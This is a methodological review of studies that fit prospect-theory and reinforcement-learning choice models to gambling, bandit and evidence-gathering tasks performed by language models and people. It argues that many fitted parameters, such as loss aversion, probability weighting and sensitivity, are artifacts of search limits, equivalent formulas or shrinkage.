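| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair of options appeared once as gains and once as losses. The prompt either stated the odds or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn with those odds. The prompts also varied the order of the options and requested one of three kinds of explanation, for a total of 324 prompts per language model. Each person answered six questions.

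The seven commercial models fall into two clusters based on their raw choices. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlate at 0.86 or more with those of a chooser who always takes the higher expected value. For the four conversational models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation is below 0.5. None of the seven closely resembles people, and the nearest, Claude Haiku, correlates with people's choices at only 0.42. People's own choices correlate with expected value at only 0.14, probably in part because the researchers selected pairs on which people tend not to choose the higher expected value.

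People were also less sensitive than the conversational models to order and framing, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. The order measure is 1 minus the average change in the share choosing an option when the order changes, and the framing measure is similar. A group that splits evenly on every menu therefore gets a perfect score on both, even if its members choose at random.

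The next table gives the fitted values from the standard four-parameter formula. In each cell, the first number comes from stated odds and the second from payoff histories. The unit of s is the largest payoff, and the search limited every parameter to between 0.01 and 1000.

| Group | rho | lambda | gamma | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.04 / 1.03 | 66 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.83 | 0.49 / 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33 / 1.04 | 1000 / 1000 | 1.16 / 0.94 | 1000 / 1000 |
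| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 / 1.05 | 1000 / 1.20 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 1000 / 1000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 1.05 | 0.83 / 1.24 | 1000 / 128 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 3.89 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 2.10 | 89 / 12 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.84 / 2.51 | 159 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 / 1.31 | 1.58 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 20 / 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.51 / 1.12 | 0.01 / 3.42 | 1.30 / 0.64 | 150 / 18 |

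No menu in the study combines a gain with a loss, so lambda measures only how firmly a group chooses among losses compared with gains, not loss aversion. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that people are extremely risk averse and loss averse when they read the odds, and close to risk neutral when they see a history.

### One set of human answers, three sets of parameters

Because choices among pure losses determine only the product of lambda and s, the main analysis by Ge and colleagues drops lambda, estimates separate sensitivities for gains and losses, and uses their ratio as a proxy for loss aversion. Another variant keeps lambda and fixes s at 1. The three formulas describe people's answers to the stated-odds menus in entirely different ways. The last two columns of the table give values for the pair with the sure $3,500, calculated from the fitted parameters.

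| Formula | rho | gamma | Loss sensitivity / gain sensitivity | Predicted gambling, gains | Predicted gambling, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda and one s | 0.04 | 0.13 | 66 | 38% | nearly 100% |
| Separate s for gains and losses | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.0001 | 36% | 50% |
| Lambda, s fixed at 1 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 4.4 | 38% | 90% |

The fit with lambda implies that people respond far more to losses than to gains, while the fit with two sensitivities implies that they barely respond to losses. But the two formulas are algebraically equivalent on these menus. For gains, both multiply the utility difference by a sensitivity s. For losses, the first multiplies it by s × lambda and the second by a separate loss sensitivity, so their predictions are identical when the loss sensitivity equals s × lambda. The two fits should therefore have produced the same rho and gamma.

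The limits of the search explain very little of the difference between the two fits. The two-sensitivity fit has a sensitivity of 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which corresponds to a lambda of about 0.0001, and the search did not allow lambda below 0.01. But with lambda at 0.01 and the other values unchanged, the predicted share of gambling on the loss menu would be 50.1% instead of 50.0%, so the formula with lambda could have matched the two-sensitivity fit almost perfectly.

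The published numbers also conflict with one another. Both fits have a reported mean squared error of about 0.004, which over six menus allows a miss of at most about 16 percentage points on any one menu. Their predictions for the sure-loss menu are 50 points apart, so at least one fit must miss by more than 16 points there. The fit with lambda is more doubtful, because its reported correlation with the human data is only 0.67. Its sure-loss prediction is so far from its other five that a correlation of 0.67 implies a mean squared error of at least 0.02. The parameter search may have stopped in the wrong place, or the printed parameters or the code may contain a mistake.

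The gamma of 0.13 is a further reason for doubt. An earlier version of the paper by Ge and colleagues interpreted it as the familiar human tendency to overweight small probabilities. But at that value, a 10% chance gets a weight of 1.10%, a 20% chance 0.95% and an 80% chance 1.14%. Someone with this gamma would underweight every probability in the study and prefer a 10% chance of a prize to a 20% chance of the same prize. When gamma is this low, the weighting formula can give a higher probability less weight than a lower one, so a lower limit of about 0.3 on gamma would have been safer than 0.01.

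The near-zero sensitivity to losses in the other fit might come from pooling people who disagree. The data cannot rule this out because each person saw each question only once. But pooling would explain why sensitivity is 96 for gains and practically zero for losses only if people disagreed much more about losses than about gains, or if their opinions about losses were much more evenly balanced.

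A restriction in the formula could also explain the estimate. Gains and losses share rho and gamma, so anyone who prefers the sure $3,500 as a gain must prefer to gamble when the amounts are losses. If a group favors the sure option in both versions, no positive loss sensitivity can reproduce that pattern, and the best fit pushes the parameter to its lower limit. The estimate would then mean that choices about losses did not mirror choices about gains. The observed share on each of the six menus would show which explanation is right, and would be more informative than any of the fitted rows.

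Six frequencies are too few to determine four parameters when three of the menus mirror the other three. The published 95% intervals for people run from 0.32 to 3.59 for rho, from 0.01 to 2.21 for gamma and from 0.01 to 189 for loss sensitivity. Ge and colleagues' procedure for computing intervals simulates 20 answers per menu. If they also used it for the human data, which probably contain more answers per menu, the intervals are wider than sampling error alone would justify. They are still a fairer summary than the point estimates.

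### What an estimate of 1000 means

A sensitivity of 1000, the upper limit of the search, shows only that a group was very consistent on these menus. The limit also distorts the other estimates. If a chooser always takes the option with the higher expected value and gamma is 1, any rho between 0.73 and 1.24 explains every choice. The pair with $100 and $96 sets the lower end of that range, and the pair with $7 and $4 sets the upper end.

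GPT-5.1 and two Olmo 3 reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI nevertheless have a fitted rho of 1.33 under stated odds, with gamma at 1.15 or 1.16. The cap on s is a more likely explanation than mild risk seeking. If payoffs are measured as fractions of the largest payoff on each menu, which seems necessary for such near-perfect fits, a risk-neutral chooser with s = 1000 takes the 33% chance of $100 only 97% of the time, because the two expected values are so close. With rho = 1.33 and gamma = 1.16, that rate rises to 99.6% and the other choices stay nearly certain. If s could go higher, rho = 1 would fit just as well.

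The fitting method makes this problem slightly worse. Ge and colleagues minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed shares instead of maximising the likelihood. For a language model that always gives the same answer, moving the prediction from 97% to 99.6% lowers the squared error by less than 0.001, so the error barely changes near the best fit. GPT-5.1's rho is 0.87 in the paper's main results, but the 95% interval in the appendix runs from 1.28 to 1.35. With a suitable gamma, either value fits a language model that maximises expected value. Some intervals have zero width, such as 832 to 832 for DeepSeek-R1's sensitivity to gains, which suggests the refits never moved away from their starting value.

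Lambda is also hard to interpret when it is at a limit. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 both have a lambda of 1000 under stated odds, but multiplying a sensitivity of 1000 by another 1000 has no observable effect. GPT-4.1's lambda is at the opposite limit, 0.01. The earlier version of the paper by Ge and colleagues described this as a very high sensitivity to gains. This value more likely means that GPT-4.1 did not mirror its choices about gains when the amounts became losses, because framing strongly affects the conversational models.

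Large differences in s are still informative, particularly between related models. With stated odds, s is 8 for the general-purpose version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 1000 for the version trained for mathematics. With payoff histories, s is 19 for the general-purpose version and only 7 for the mathematical one. So mathematical training made this model consistent when it could calculate with stated odds, but not when it was given payoff histories.

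The conversational models' sensitivities also reflect both noisy responses to utility and position bias. The utility formula ignores the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first option chooses each one half the time and appears to have no sensitivity to utility. Order strongly affected the conversational models, so position bias probably explains part of the gap between them and the reasoning models. Adding a position term to the log-odds would separate the two kinds of inconsistency.

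Ge and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 after successive stages of training, beginning with fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preferences between answers. They found no systematic effect of the later stages and suspect that the fine-tuning separates reasoning from conversational models. Their estimates from stated odds fit this view, since the 7B reasoning model already has a gain sensitivity of 1000 after fine-tuning. But with histories, the same model has a sensitivity of 22 after fine-tuning and reaches 1000 only after preference training. The 32B version already has a sensitivity of 418 after fine-tuning, so the smaller model's jump may not be typical.

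### Screening models by how well the formula fits

Before interpreting a language model's fitted parameters, one should check that the formula describes its choices. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes this check explicit. The researchers gave seven language models 35 menus that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had developed for a study in Vietnam. Twenty-eight menus contain only gains and seven are mixed gambles, so the design can separate loss aversion from sensitivity. Each model answered every menu 256 times. The researchers fitted rho, lambda and gamma by maximum likelihood, with s fixed at 1.

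They accept a fit if the mean absolute error in the predicted shares is at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R2 against a coin flip is at least 0.10.

| Group | rho | lambda | gamma | Mean error | Pseudo-R2 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Vietnam) | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 | no |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 | yes |
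| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 | no |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 | yes |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 | yes |

The screen removes Llama, whose predicted shares are wrong by 33 percentage points on average, but it does not guarantee that the remaining models' parameters make sense. Qwen2.5 7B passes with a gamma that turns a 30% chance into a 2% chance and a lambda that makes losses almost irrelevant. Its lambda of 0.01 and GPT-5 Mini's of 4.00 both appear to be limits of the search. A third condition, that no parameter of interest lies at a limit, would have excluded both models.

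The threshold for pseudo-R2 also penalises models whose choices are close to even. If a model splits 60 to 40 on every menu, even a formula that predicts each share exactly has a pseudo-R2 of only 0.03. Reaching 0.10 requires splits of about 69 to 31. The error in predicted shares is a better test of the formula, but when a model's choices are close to even, predicting 50% everywhere also gives a small error. One should therefore also compare the formula's fit with that of a constant choice probability.

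Fixing s at 1 can also make noisy choices look like risk aversion. In one of the menus, the safer option pays $40 with a 30% chance and otherwise $10, and the riskier one pays $68 with a 10% chance and otherwise $5. The safer option is worth $7.70 more on average, so a risk-neutral chooser with s = 1 would take it more than 99.9% of the time. A model that takes it 78% of the time could have rho = 0.5 and s = 1, or it could be risk-neutral with s = 0.165. All seven models have a rho between 0.43 and 0.60 when s is fixed at 1. Some of this apparent risk aversion may be noise, and refitting the answers with a free s would show how much.

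The researchers also tested whether preferences stay the same when words replace numbers. They first offered each model a choice between, say, a 45% chance of $100 and a prize it was "likely" to win. They varied the percentage to find the point at which the model chose each option half the time. For "likely", this switching point was 65% for Qwen2.5 32B, 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with about 80% in an earlier study of people's interpretations.

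Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rank such expressions reliably. This is true of the extremes, but Qwen2.5 7B's switching point is 20% for "unlikely", compared with 5% for "likely". A switching point may also reflect an aversion to vagueness, so a model that chooses a 5% chance over a "likely" prize may not interpret "likely" as 5%.

They then replaced the percentages in the original menus with words, using each model's own switching points. Qwen2.5 32B's rho stayed between 0.56 and 0.65, while its lambda ranged from 0.95 to 2.01. The words did not always preserve the original odds. For Llama, the 30% and 70% outcomes of a single gamble became "likely" and "almost certain", which cannot both be true. Its switching points for these expressions are 42% and 88%, which resemble the original odds only after they are rescaled to add up to 100%. A shift in the parameters could therefore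 come from confusing prompts.

One version of the test used words only in the gain menus and left the mixed gambles unchanged. Mistral's lambda still fell from 0.57 to 0.01, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 0.01 to 4.00. Lambda has no effect on gain menus, so the words there can't have changed it directly. If the words changed the estimates of rho and gamma, the lambda that best fits the mixed gambles would change too. The models could also see their own recent decisions in the prompt, so different answers on the gain menus may have influenced later ones. Neither explanation requires a change in attitudes to losses. Estimating s freely and asking each question in a fresh session would remove both sources of error.

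### Loss aversion in mixed gambles

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* comes closer to measuring loss aversion itself. Nine language models each made 2,700 choices between a sure sum and an even-chance gamble, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Each model's choices came from 30 simulated participants, which are separate runs of the model with different menus. A third of the menus were mixed gambles, and the study estimates lambda from these alone. The formula omits gamma because every gamble had even odds. It has separate curvatures for gains and losses, and s is a free parameter.

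The estimates of lambda range from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, while the usual human benchmarks are 2.25 from Tversky and Kahneman and 1.96 from a recent meta-analysis. Maverick's estimate deserves little weight because no utility formula based on money describes its choices well. Its pseudo-R2 is negative when the baseline is a constant choice probability and about 0.09 when the baseline is a coin flip. The second value is below the 0.10 threshold of Wang and colleagues, which would exclude Maverick and keep the other eight models, whose lambdas range from 0.88 to 1.19.

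Maverick's lambda also depends on the unit of money, because its curvature differs between gains (0.44) and losses (0.31). It is 1.59 in pounds but would be 2.95 in pence. A better measure is the ratio of the weight of a loss to the weight of an equal gain at a stated amount. At £10, this ratio is 1.16 for Maverick, 1.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.80 for GPT-4o mini, and between 1.00 and 1.04 for the other six. All nine models are well below the human benchmarks, so the finding does not depend on the unit or on whether we trust Maverick's fit.

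The result is also reasonably robust to changes in the formula and the prompt. With one shared curvature and all the menus, lambda for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is 1.07, compared with 1.05 in the more flexible fit to mixed gambles. It rises to 1.18 when the prompt includes the model's earlier answers and to 1.28 when all the gambles appear in a single prompt. These differences are larger than expected from the standard errors if the preference were fixed, but none of the values is close to 2. The main weakness is that no people faced the same gambles. The human benchmarks come from other experiments, often with different amounts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

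The researchers in this study also screen their fits, but they do not interpret lambda when the fit is too good, meaning that the fitted formula predicts at least 98% of choices. In a second experiment on stock trading, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 chose almost entirely by expected value and declined every gamble whose possible gain and loss were equal. Any lambda slightly above 1 explains these choices, so they contain little information about its exact value, even though the program reported 1.106 with a narrow interval.

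The two screens work well together. The reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study easily pass a test of fit, but several would probably fail the test for excessive consistency.

In the affect study, the models also rated how a gain or loss would feel. When each amount appeared in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses across the whole range. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the advantage for gains disappeared or reversed. A gamble always presents several outcomes together, so the lack of a strong asymmetry between gains and losses in the models' choices is consistent with these joint ratings. The isolated ratings are a poor measure of the utilities behind the choices.

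When Kimi K2.5's earlier answers were in the prompt, prospect theory with separate parameters for each of the 30 runs predicted choices better than a formula based on the model's own ratings, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The formula did better when prospect theory used the same parameters for all runs, but the ratings differed between runs. Runs of one model can apparently develop different tendencies when their earlier answers are in the prompt, much as people differ from one another, so pooling the runs lowers the fitted sensitivity.

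### Results that hold under more than one formula

Payoff histories offer a further test of the two equivalent formulas. They should make the parameters easier to determine, because the sampled payoffs give each history slightly different odds and there are 48 history menus, compared with six that state the odds. The table compares the 95% intervals for rho from the fit with lambda, reported in the earlier version of the paper by Ge and colleagues, with those from the fit with two sensitivities.

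| Group | Lambda and one s | Separate s for gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 to 1.24 | 0.78 to 1.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.04 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.05 to 1.06 | 0.97 to 1.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.62 to 1.06 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 to 1.39 | 1.46 to 1.68 |
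| GPT-4.1 | 1.09 to 1.16 | 1.44 to 1.59 |

For people, the two formulas now give similar estimates, both compatible with risk neutrality and with equal sensitivity to gains and losses. This agreement makes the human estimates from histories much more credible than those from stated odds, though the intervals are wide enough to allow moderate risk aversion or risk seeking.

The two fits use equivalent formulas and the same answers, yet their intervals do not overlap for six of the seven language models. Claude Haiku is risk averse in one fit and slightly risk seeking in the other. The printed intervals omit the largest source of error, which is where the search stops. For the three reasoning models, the disagreement is too small to change the conclusion that they are close to risk neutral on these menus. For the conversational models, it is large enough that the fitted values of rho cannot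 reliably rank them against people or each other.

Gemini 2.5 Flash has similar lambdas in the stated-odds experiments by Ge and colleagues (1.58) and Wang and colleagues (1.50). This is not evidence that loss aversion replicates, because the first estimate comes from menus without mixed gambles and so does not measure loss aversion. The estimates of rho are 0.95 and 0.50, respectively. Wang and colleagues fixed s at 1, but their prompt also differed in telling the model not to calculate expected values, so we can't attribute the whole gap in rho to fixing s.

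The more durable findings are visible in the choices before any fitting. Reasoning models mostly follow expected value and are less affected by the order of the options, while conversational models respond strongly to order and framing. Weak loss aversion in small mixed gambles also persists across several changes of formula and context. By contrast, the human lambda and gamma from the stated-odds menus, the exact risk attitudes of the reasoning models, and most fitted differences among conversational models depend on the researchers' decisions about the formula or the search.

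## Experiments on learning and evidence gathering

In the experiments on gambles, each menu contained all the information the chooser needed. Psychologists also study tasks in which people must learn what the options are worth from the results of their earlier choices. Choice models for these tasks have extra parameters, such as how quickly old results fade from memory, so a fit describes how a group learns as well as what it prefers.

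### The likelihood, round by round

In a common task, the chooser repeatedly picks between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the standard model, in which the chooser keeps a value for each machine, starting at zero. After each play, the value of the machine just played moves a fraction of the way towards the result. This fraction is called the learning rate. The logit rule, with sensitivity s, then turns the values into choice probabilities for the next round. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, s is 2 and a win counts as 1.

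| Round | Value of X | Value of Y | Choice | Probability of that choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | X | 0.50 | win |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | X | 0.73 | nothing |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | Y | 0.38 | win |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Y | 0.62 | nothing |

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the four probabilities, or −2.45. We compute the values in each row from the actual choices and results, and we recompute the whole table for a different learning rate. Because every player has a different history, we can't group the answers by menu as we did with gambles.

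The learning rate and s can partly compensate for each other. After the first win, the value of X equals the learning rate, so the second choice depends only on the learning rate times s. A learning rate of 0.25 with s = 4 therefore also gives a 0.73 probability of choosing X. The two settings give different predictions only from the third round. With the lower learning rate, X retains a larger share of its value from the first win, and the probability of choosing Y is 0.32. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that the fitting problem for a closely related model is not convex, so the search needs several starting points.

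People may also repeat a choice out of habit. Wilson and Collins describe a model with a separate term for how often the player has recently chosen each machine. Without such a term, habit distorts the other parameters. This probably happened in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), which had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose between two planets for 100 rounds, 200 times per condition. When both planets paid out a quarter of the time, most runs settled on one planet, and at temperature zero the models switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. The average s was above 4.998 in every such condition, close to the maximum allowed value of 5.

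Wang, Ward and Zhang interpret this as genuinely deterministic choice, though they also suggest that a repetition term could show whether the formula is wrong. It does look wrong. If a win counts as 1, the value of a planet that wins a quarter of the time stays near 0.25. With s = 5, the formula then predicts that the model will leave it for an untried planet about 22% of the time, far more often than it did. The limit also hides a real change in behaviour, since DeepSeek switched after about 15% of losses at temperature 2 but its estimated s was still at the limit.

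### Four buttons, one of them biased

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, use a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. Each game has four buttons. One shows red with probability 0.9 and otherwise green, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased button. Only the final answer earns points. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, so researchers can see what players do when they can't press their favourite.

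The instructions give these probabilities, so Bayes' rule gives the exact chance that each button is the biased one. A red result multiplies a button's odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a green one multiplies them by 0.2, so one green outweighs two reds. An optimal agent always presses the available button that is most likely to be biased, and at the end names the most likely button. It succeeds in 42% of two-round games, 83% of fifteen-round games, and 68% of games on average.

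Guiomar and colleagues had 46 people play 100 games each and also tested 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 36 conditions. People succeeded in 61% of games. They lost 1.5 percentage points relative to the optimum by pressing less informative buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion. At high effort, the eight models lost more through their presses (5.1 points on average) than through their conclusions (2.9). At low effort, they lost about 8 points through their presses and 14 through their conclusions.

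The choice model starts from the logarithms of the Bayesian probabilities and adds several ways to depart from the optimal agent.

- Memory (β in the paper) sets how much each result counts. At zero, all results count equally. A positive value means forgetting: the human estimate of 0.081 leaves the first result of a fifteen-round game with about a third of its weight. A negative value gives more weight to early results. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low effort it is −2.34, so the second result counts a tenth as much as the first.
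- Final-choice sharpness (κ_f) is the sensitivity of the final answer to these remembered beliefs. Beliefs, unlike utilities, have a natural unit. With perfect memory and no biases, a sharpness of 1 means naming each button as often as it is likely to be the biased one, and higher values mean favouring the likeliest button more strongly.
- Sampling gain (m) is the corresponding sensitivity for presses. The formula makes this sensitivity grow during the game, in proportion to the number of results seen, until it reaches m in the last round.
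- Choice biases are preferences for particular letters, estimated separately for presses and final answers. Inertia is a tendency to press the same button again.
- Awareness of blocked buttons is a penalty on pressing a button that is unavailable.

The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of every press and final answer. An average game has 8.5 presses and one final answer, so most of the evidence about memory comes from the presses. Giving too little weight to every result flattens the final choice in the same way as answering carelessly, so we can't tell from sharpness which of the two a player is doing.

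### Where people and language models fall

The table shows the fitted values for some of the groups, with success rates calculated from the published losses. Apertus is a family of open Swiss models, and Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama that researchers trained on human choices from psychology experiments.

| Group | Memory | Sampling gain | Final sharpness | Inertia | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
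| Optimal agent | 0.00 | 3.76 | 10.51 | 0.65 | 68% |
| People | 0.08 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 0.06 | 61% |
| GPT-5, low effort | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.45 | 45% |
| GPT-5, extended | −0.01 | 0.63 | 2.06 | 0.05 | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | −0.10 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 0.42 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini, extended | −0.02 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 0.26 | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | −2.34 | 2.04 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b, extended | −0.05 | 0.45 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 59% |
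| Apertus 8B | −2.55 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Centaur 70B | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 1.64 | 29% |

With extended reasoning, all eight models have almost perfect memory and a final sharpness between 1.6 and 2.1, close to the human value. Their sampling gain, between 0.45 and 0.79, is less than half the human value. Many of the plain models have a sharpness near zero, so the evidence hardly affects their final answers.

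A low sampling gain can come from systematic as well as haphazard pressing. The formula only allows evidence to draw a player towards the more likely buttons, so a model that deliberately tried each button in turn would get a low gain even if it did so perfectly consistently. Inertia can't account for this habit either, because the search didn't allow inertia values below 0.05, and 11 of the 36 conditions are at that limit.

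The human values come from a single fit to all 46 people. Their individual success rates run from 37% to 77%, a wider range than luck over 100 games would produce, so they differ in skill. Pooling people who differ in skill can lower the estimated sensitivities. Pooling can also hide letter biases, because the biases of people who favour A and people who favour D cancel, whereas repeated runs of one model tend to share the same bias. For presses, the human weights for the four letters lie between 0.22 and 0.28, while those of GPT-5 mini at low effort run from 0.02 to 0.59, but individual people may be more biased than the pooled weights suggest.

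The screen did not let people press an unavailable button, so any sufficiently large value for awareness of blocked buttons fits the human data equally well, and the fitted value of 29 does not measure people's awareness. The language models answered in text and could choose an unavailable button. Guiomar and colleagues mention this difference as a reason not to compare rates of invalid choices, but it applies equally to the fitted parameter.

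### Which parameters the data pin down

Guiomar and colleagues fitted each group's data 15 times, using three overlapping subsets of its games and five random starting points for each subset. Comparing the starting points checks whether the search's result depends on where it begins. The subsets are less informative about sampling error because any two share half their games, so the spread of the 15 estimates is not a standard error.

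They also ran a recovery study at each group's fitted values and report that the parameters recover well, except that memory is weakly identified for players who choose almost at random. Memory affects choices only after the formula multiplies it by the sampling gain or the final sharpness, so it has almost no effect when both are near zero.

For people, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, and the optimal agent, the researchers also plotted likelihood surfaces for pairs of parameters and described them as well behaved. The next table lists their checks, the limits of the search, and what the design allows.

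| Parameter | People | GPT-5 mini, extended | Optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | pinned down | pinned down | pinned down |
| Final sharpness | pinned down | pinned down | only a lower limit |
| Sampling gain | pinned down | pinned down | doubtful |
| Inertia | close to the lower limit of the search | pinned down | doubtful |
| Awareness of blocked buttons | only a lower limit | rough, from a handful of slips | only a lower limit |

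The optimal agent never names a less likely button, so its sharpness has no finite best value, and the published estimate of 10.5 is above the stated upper limit of 7. The sampling gain, by contrast, seems too low. If the simulated agent always pressed the most likely available button, a higher gain would always fit better and the estimate should be at its own limit of 7, but it is 3.76. These problems make the optimal agent a poor benchmark for distances in the parameter space, though it is still a sound one for success rates.

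Each surface is a slice in two parameters rather than a profile, so it can miss a ridge that involves three, which memory, sampling gain and final sharpness could form. In a fifteen-round game, raising memory from 0 to 0.1 cuts the total weight of the evidence from 15 to about 8, and the gain and sharpness would both have to nearly double to keep the choices roughly the same. A surface for memory and gain holds sharpness fixed, so it makes forgetting look less compatible with the data than it is. The mix of game lengths helps to separate the three parameters, because in a two-round game the same change in memory removes only 5% of the weight. A profile would show how much the mix helps.

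The fitted model also predicts held-out games better than a baseline that uses only how often each group picks each letter. For people, the improvement is 6.5 units of log-likelihood per game. However, if the baseline doesn't account for blocked buttons, a model that chooses at random among the available buttons would also beat it by about 6.5. A baseline restricted to the available buttons would test the memory and gain parameters much better.

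### Bayesian fits to three psychological tasks

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 360 people in Xi'an, 120 per task, with five language models. It fits a different choice model to each task using hierarchical Bayesian methods. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players learn over 80 rounds which of four decks pay best in the long run. Estimated lambda averages 1.10 for people and ranges from 0.72 for GPT-4o to 1.87 for DeepSeek-R1.

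The Cambridge Gambling Task requires no learning, because it displays the odds. Ten boxes are coloured red or blue, in ratios from 6:4 to 9:1, and one contains a coin. The player guesses the colour of that box and bets between 5% and 95% of their points. The table shows average estimates, in the paper's own units.

| Group | Probability distortion | Risk aversion | Consistency of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
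| People | 2.93 | 63.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.98 | 419 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.76 | 0.79 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.33 | 692 | 7.2 |
| o4-mini | 4.99 | 0.010 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.81 | 0.002 | 125 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the language models distort probabilities more than people do, seeing likely events as even more likely. But in their formula the distortion parameter also controls the colour guess. Apart from a bias for one colour, the log-odds of guessing red equal the distortion parameter times the true log-odds of red. The parameter therefore works like the final-choice sharpness in the button task, and a player who saw the odds correctly and always guessed the more common colour would get the highest estimate allowed. The models guessed the more common colour almost every time. The upper limit was 5, and even at that value the formula predicts only 88% such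 guesses at a 6:4 ratio, so consistent guessing alone would be expected to produce estimates close to 5.

The risk-aversion estimates are just as hard to interpret. The parameter multiplies the points left after a loss, inside a logarithm. Once it is large, it adds nearly the same constant to the utility of every bet and stops affecting choices, so the difference between 64 for people and 692 for Gemini means almost nothing for behaviour. At Gemini's average estimates, with 100 points and a 6:4 ratio, the published formula predicts an average bet of about 58%, yet Gemini typically bet less than 30%. Either the formula cannot describe Gemini's bets or the published version differs from the one that was fitted.

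At the other extreme, Li and colleagues call Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek risk seeking. o4-mini and DeepSeek bet about 90% at every ratio. A larger bet on the more common colour always has a higher expected payoff, so a risk-neutral player would also bet the maximum every time, and the task can't distinguish risk seeking from risk neutrality. The consistency estimates multiply utilities that depend on risk aversion, so they have no common unit across groups.

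The third task, card sorting, shows how Bayesian estimates can mislead when they replace maximum-likelihood ones. Players must discover a matching rule that changes without warning, and one parameter measures how strongly they respond to being told they were right. It averages 0.9974 for people and 0.9997 for GPT-4o, on a scale that ends at 1. Li and colleagues report this as a difference of 19 standard deviations, because the standard deviation among the 120 people is only 0.0002. Shrinkage towards the group average is a likelier explanation for that small spread than 120 students being so alike. Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel (2019), in *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, also found in simulations of a similar model that fitting tended to underestimate medium and high values of this parameter.

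Boehm, Marsman and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models*, explain why it is a mistake to put such estimates into an ordinary significance test, as was done here. Suppose the noise in each person's own estimate is as large as the true variation between people. Shrinkage then moves every estimate halfway to its group's average and halves the standard error the test calculates. Two groups with identical preferences would appear to differ about a third of the time instead of 5%. Boehm and colleagues recommend estimating the group difference inside the hierarchical model. According to a commentary on *Altered learning under uncertainty in unmedicated mood and anxiety disorders*, even this can give false confidence when parameters compensate for one another, because the estimated variation within a group may then be too small.

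*Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* reports that, in a task where the better option changes during play, group priors made individual estimates far more reliable than maximum likelihood did. But group priors don't help when a whole group chooses with perfect consistency. Maximum likelihood then puts the group's estimate exactly at the limit of the allowed range, which is easy to notice, whereas a posterior average falls just below the limit with a narrow interval and can be mistaken for a precise measurement.

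### Whether nearness shows a shared process

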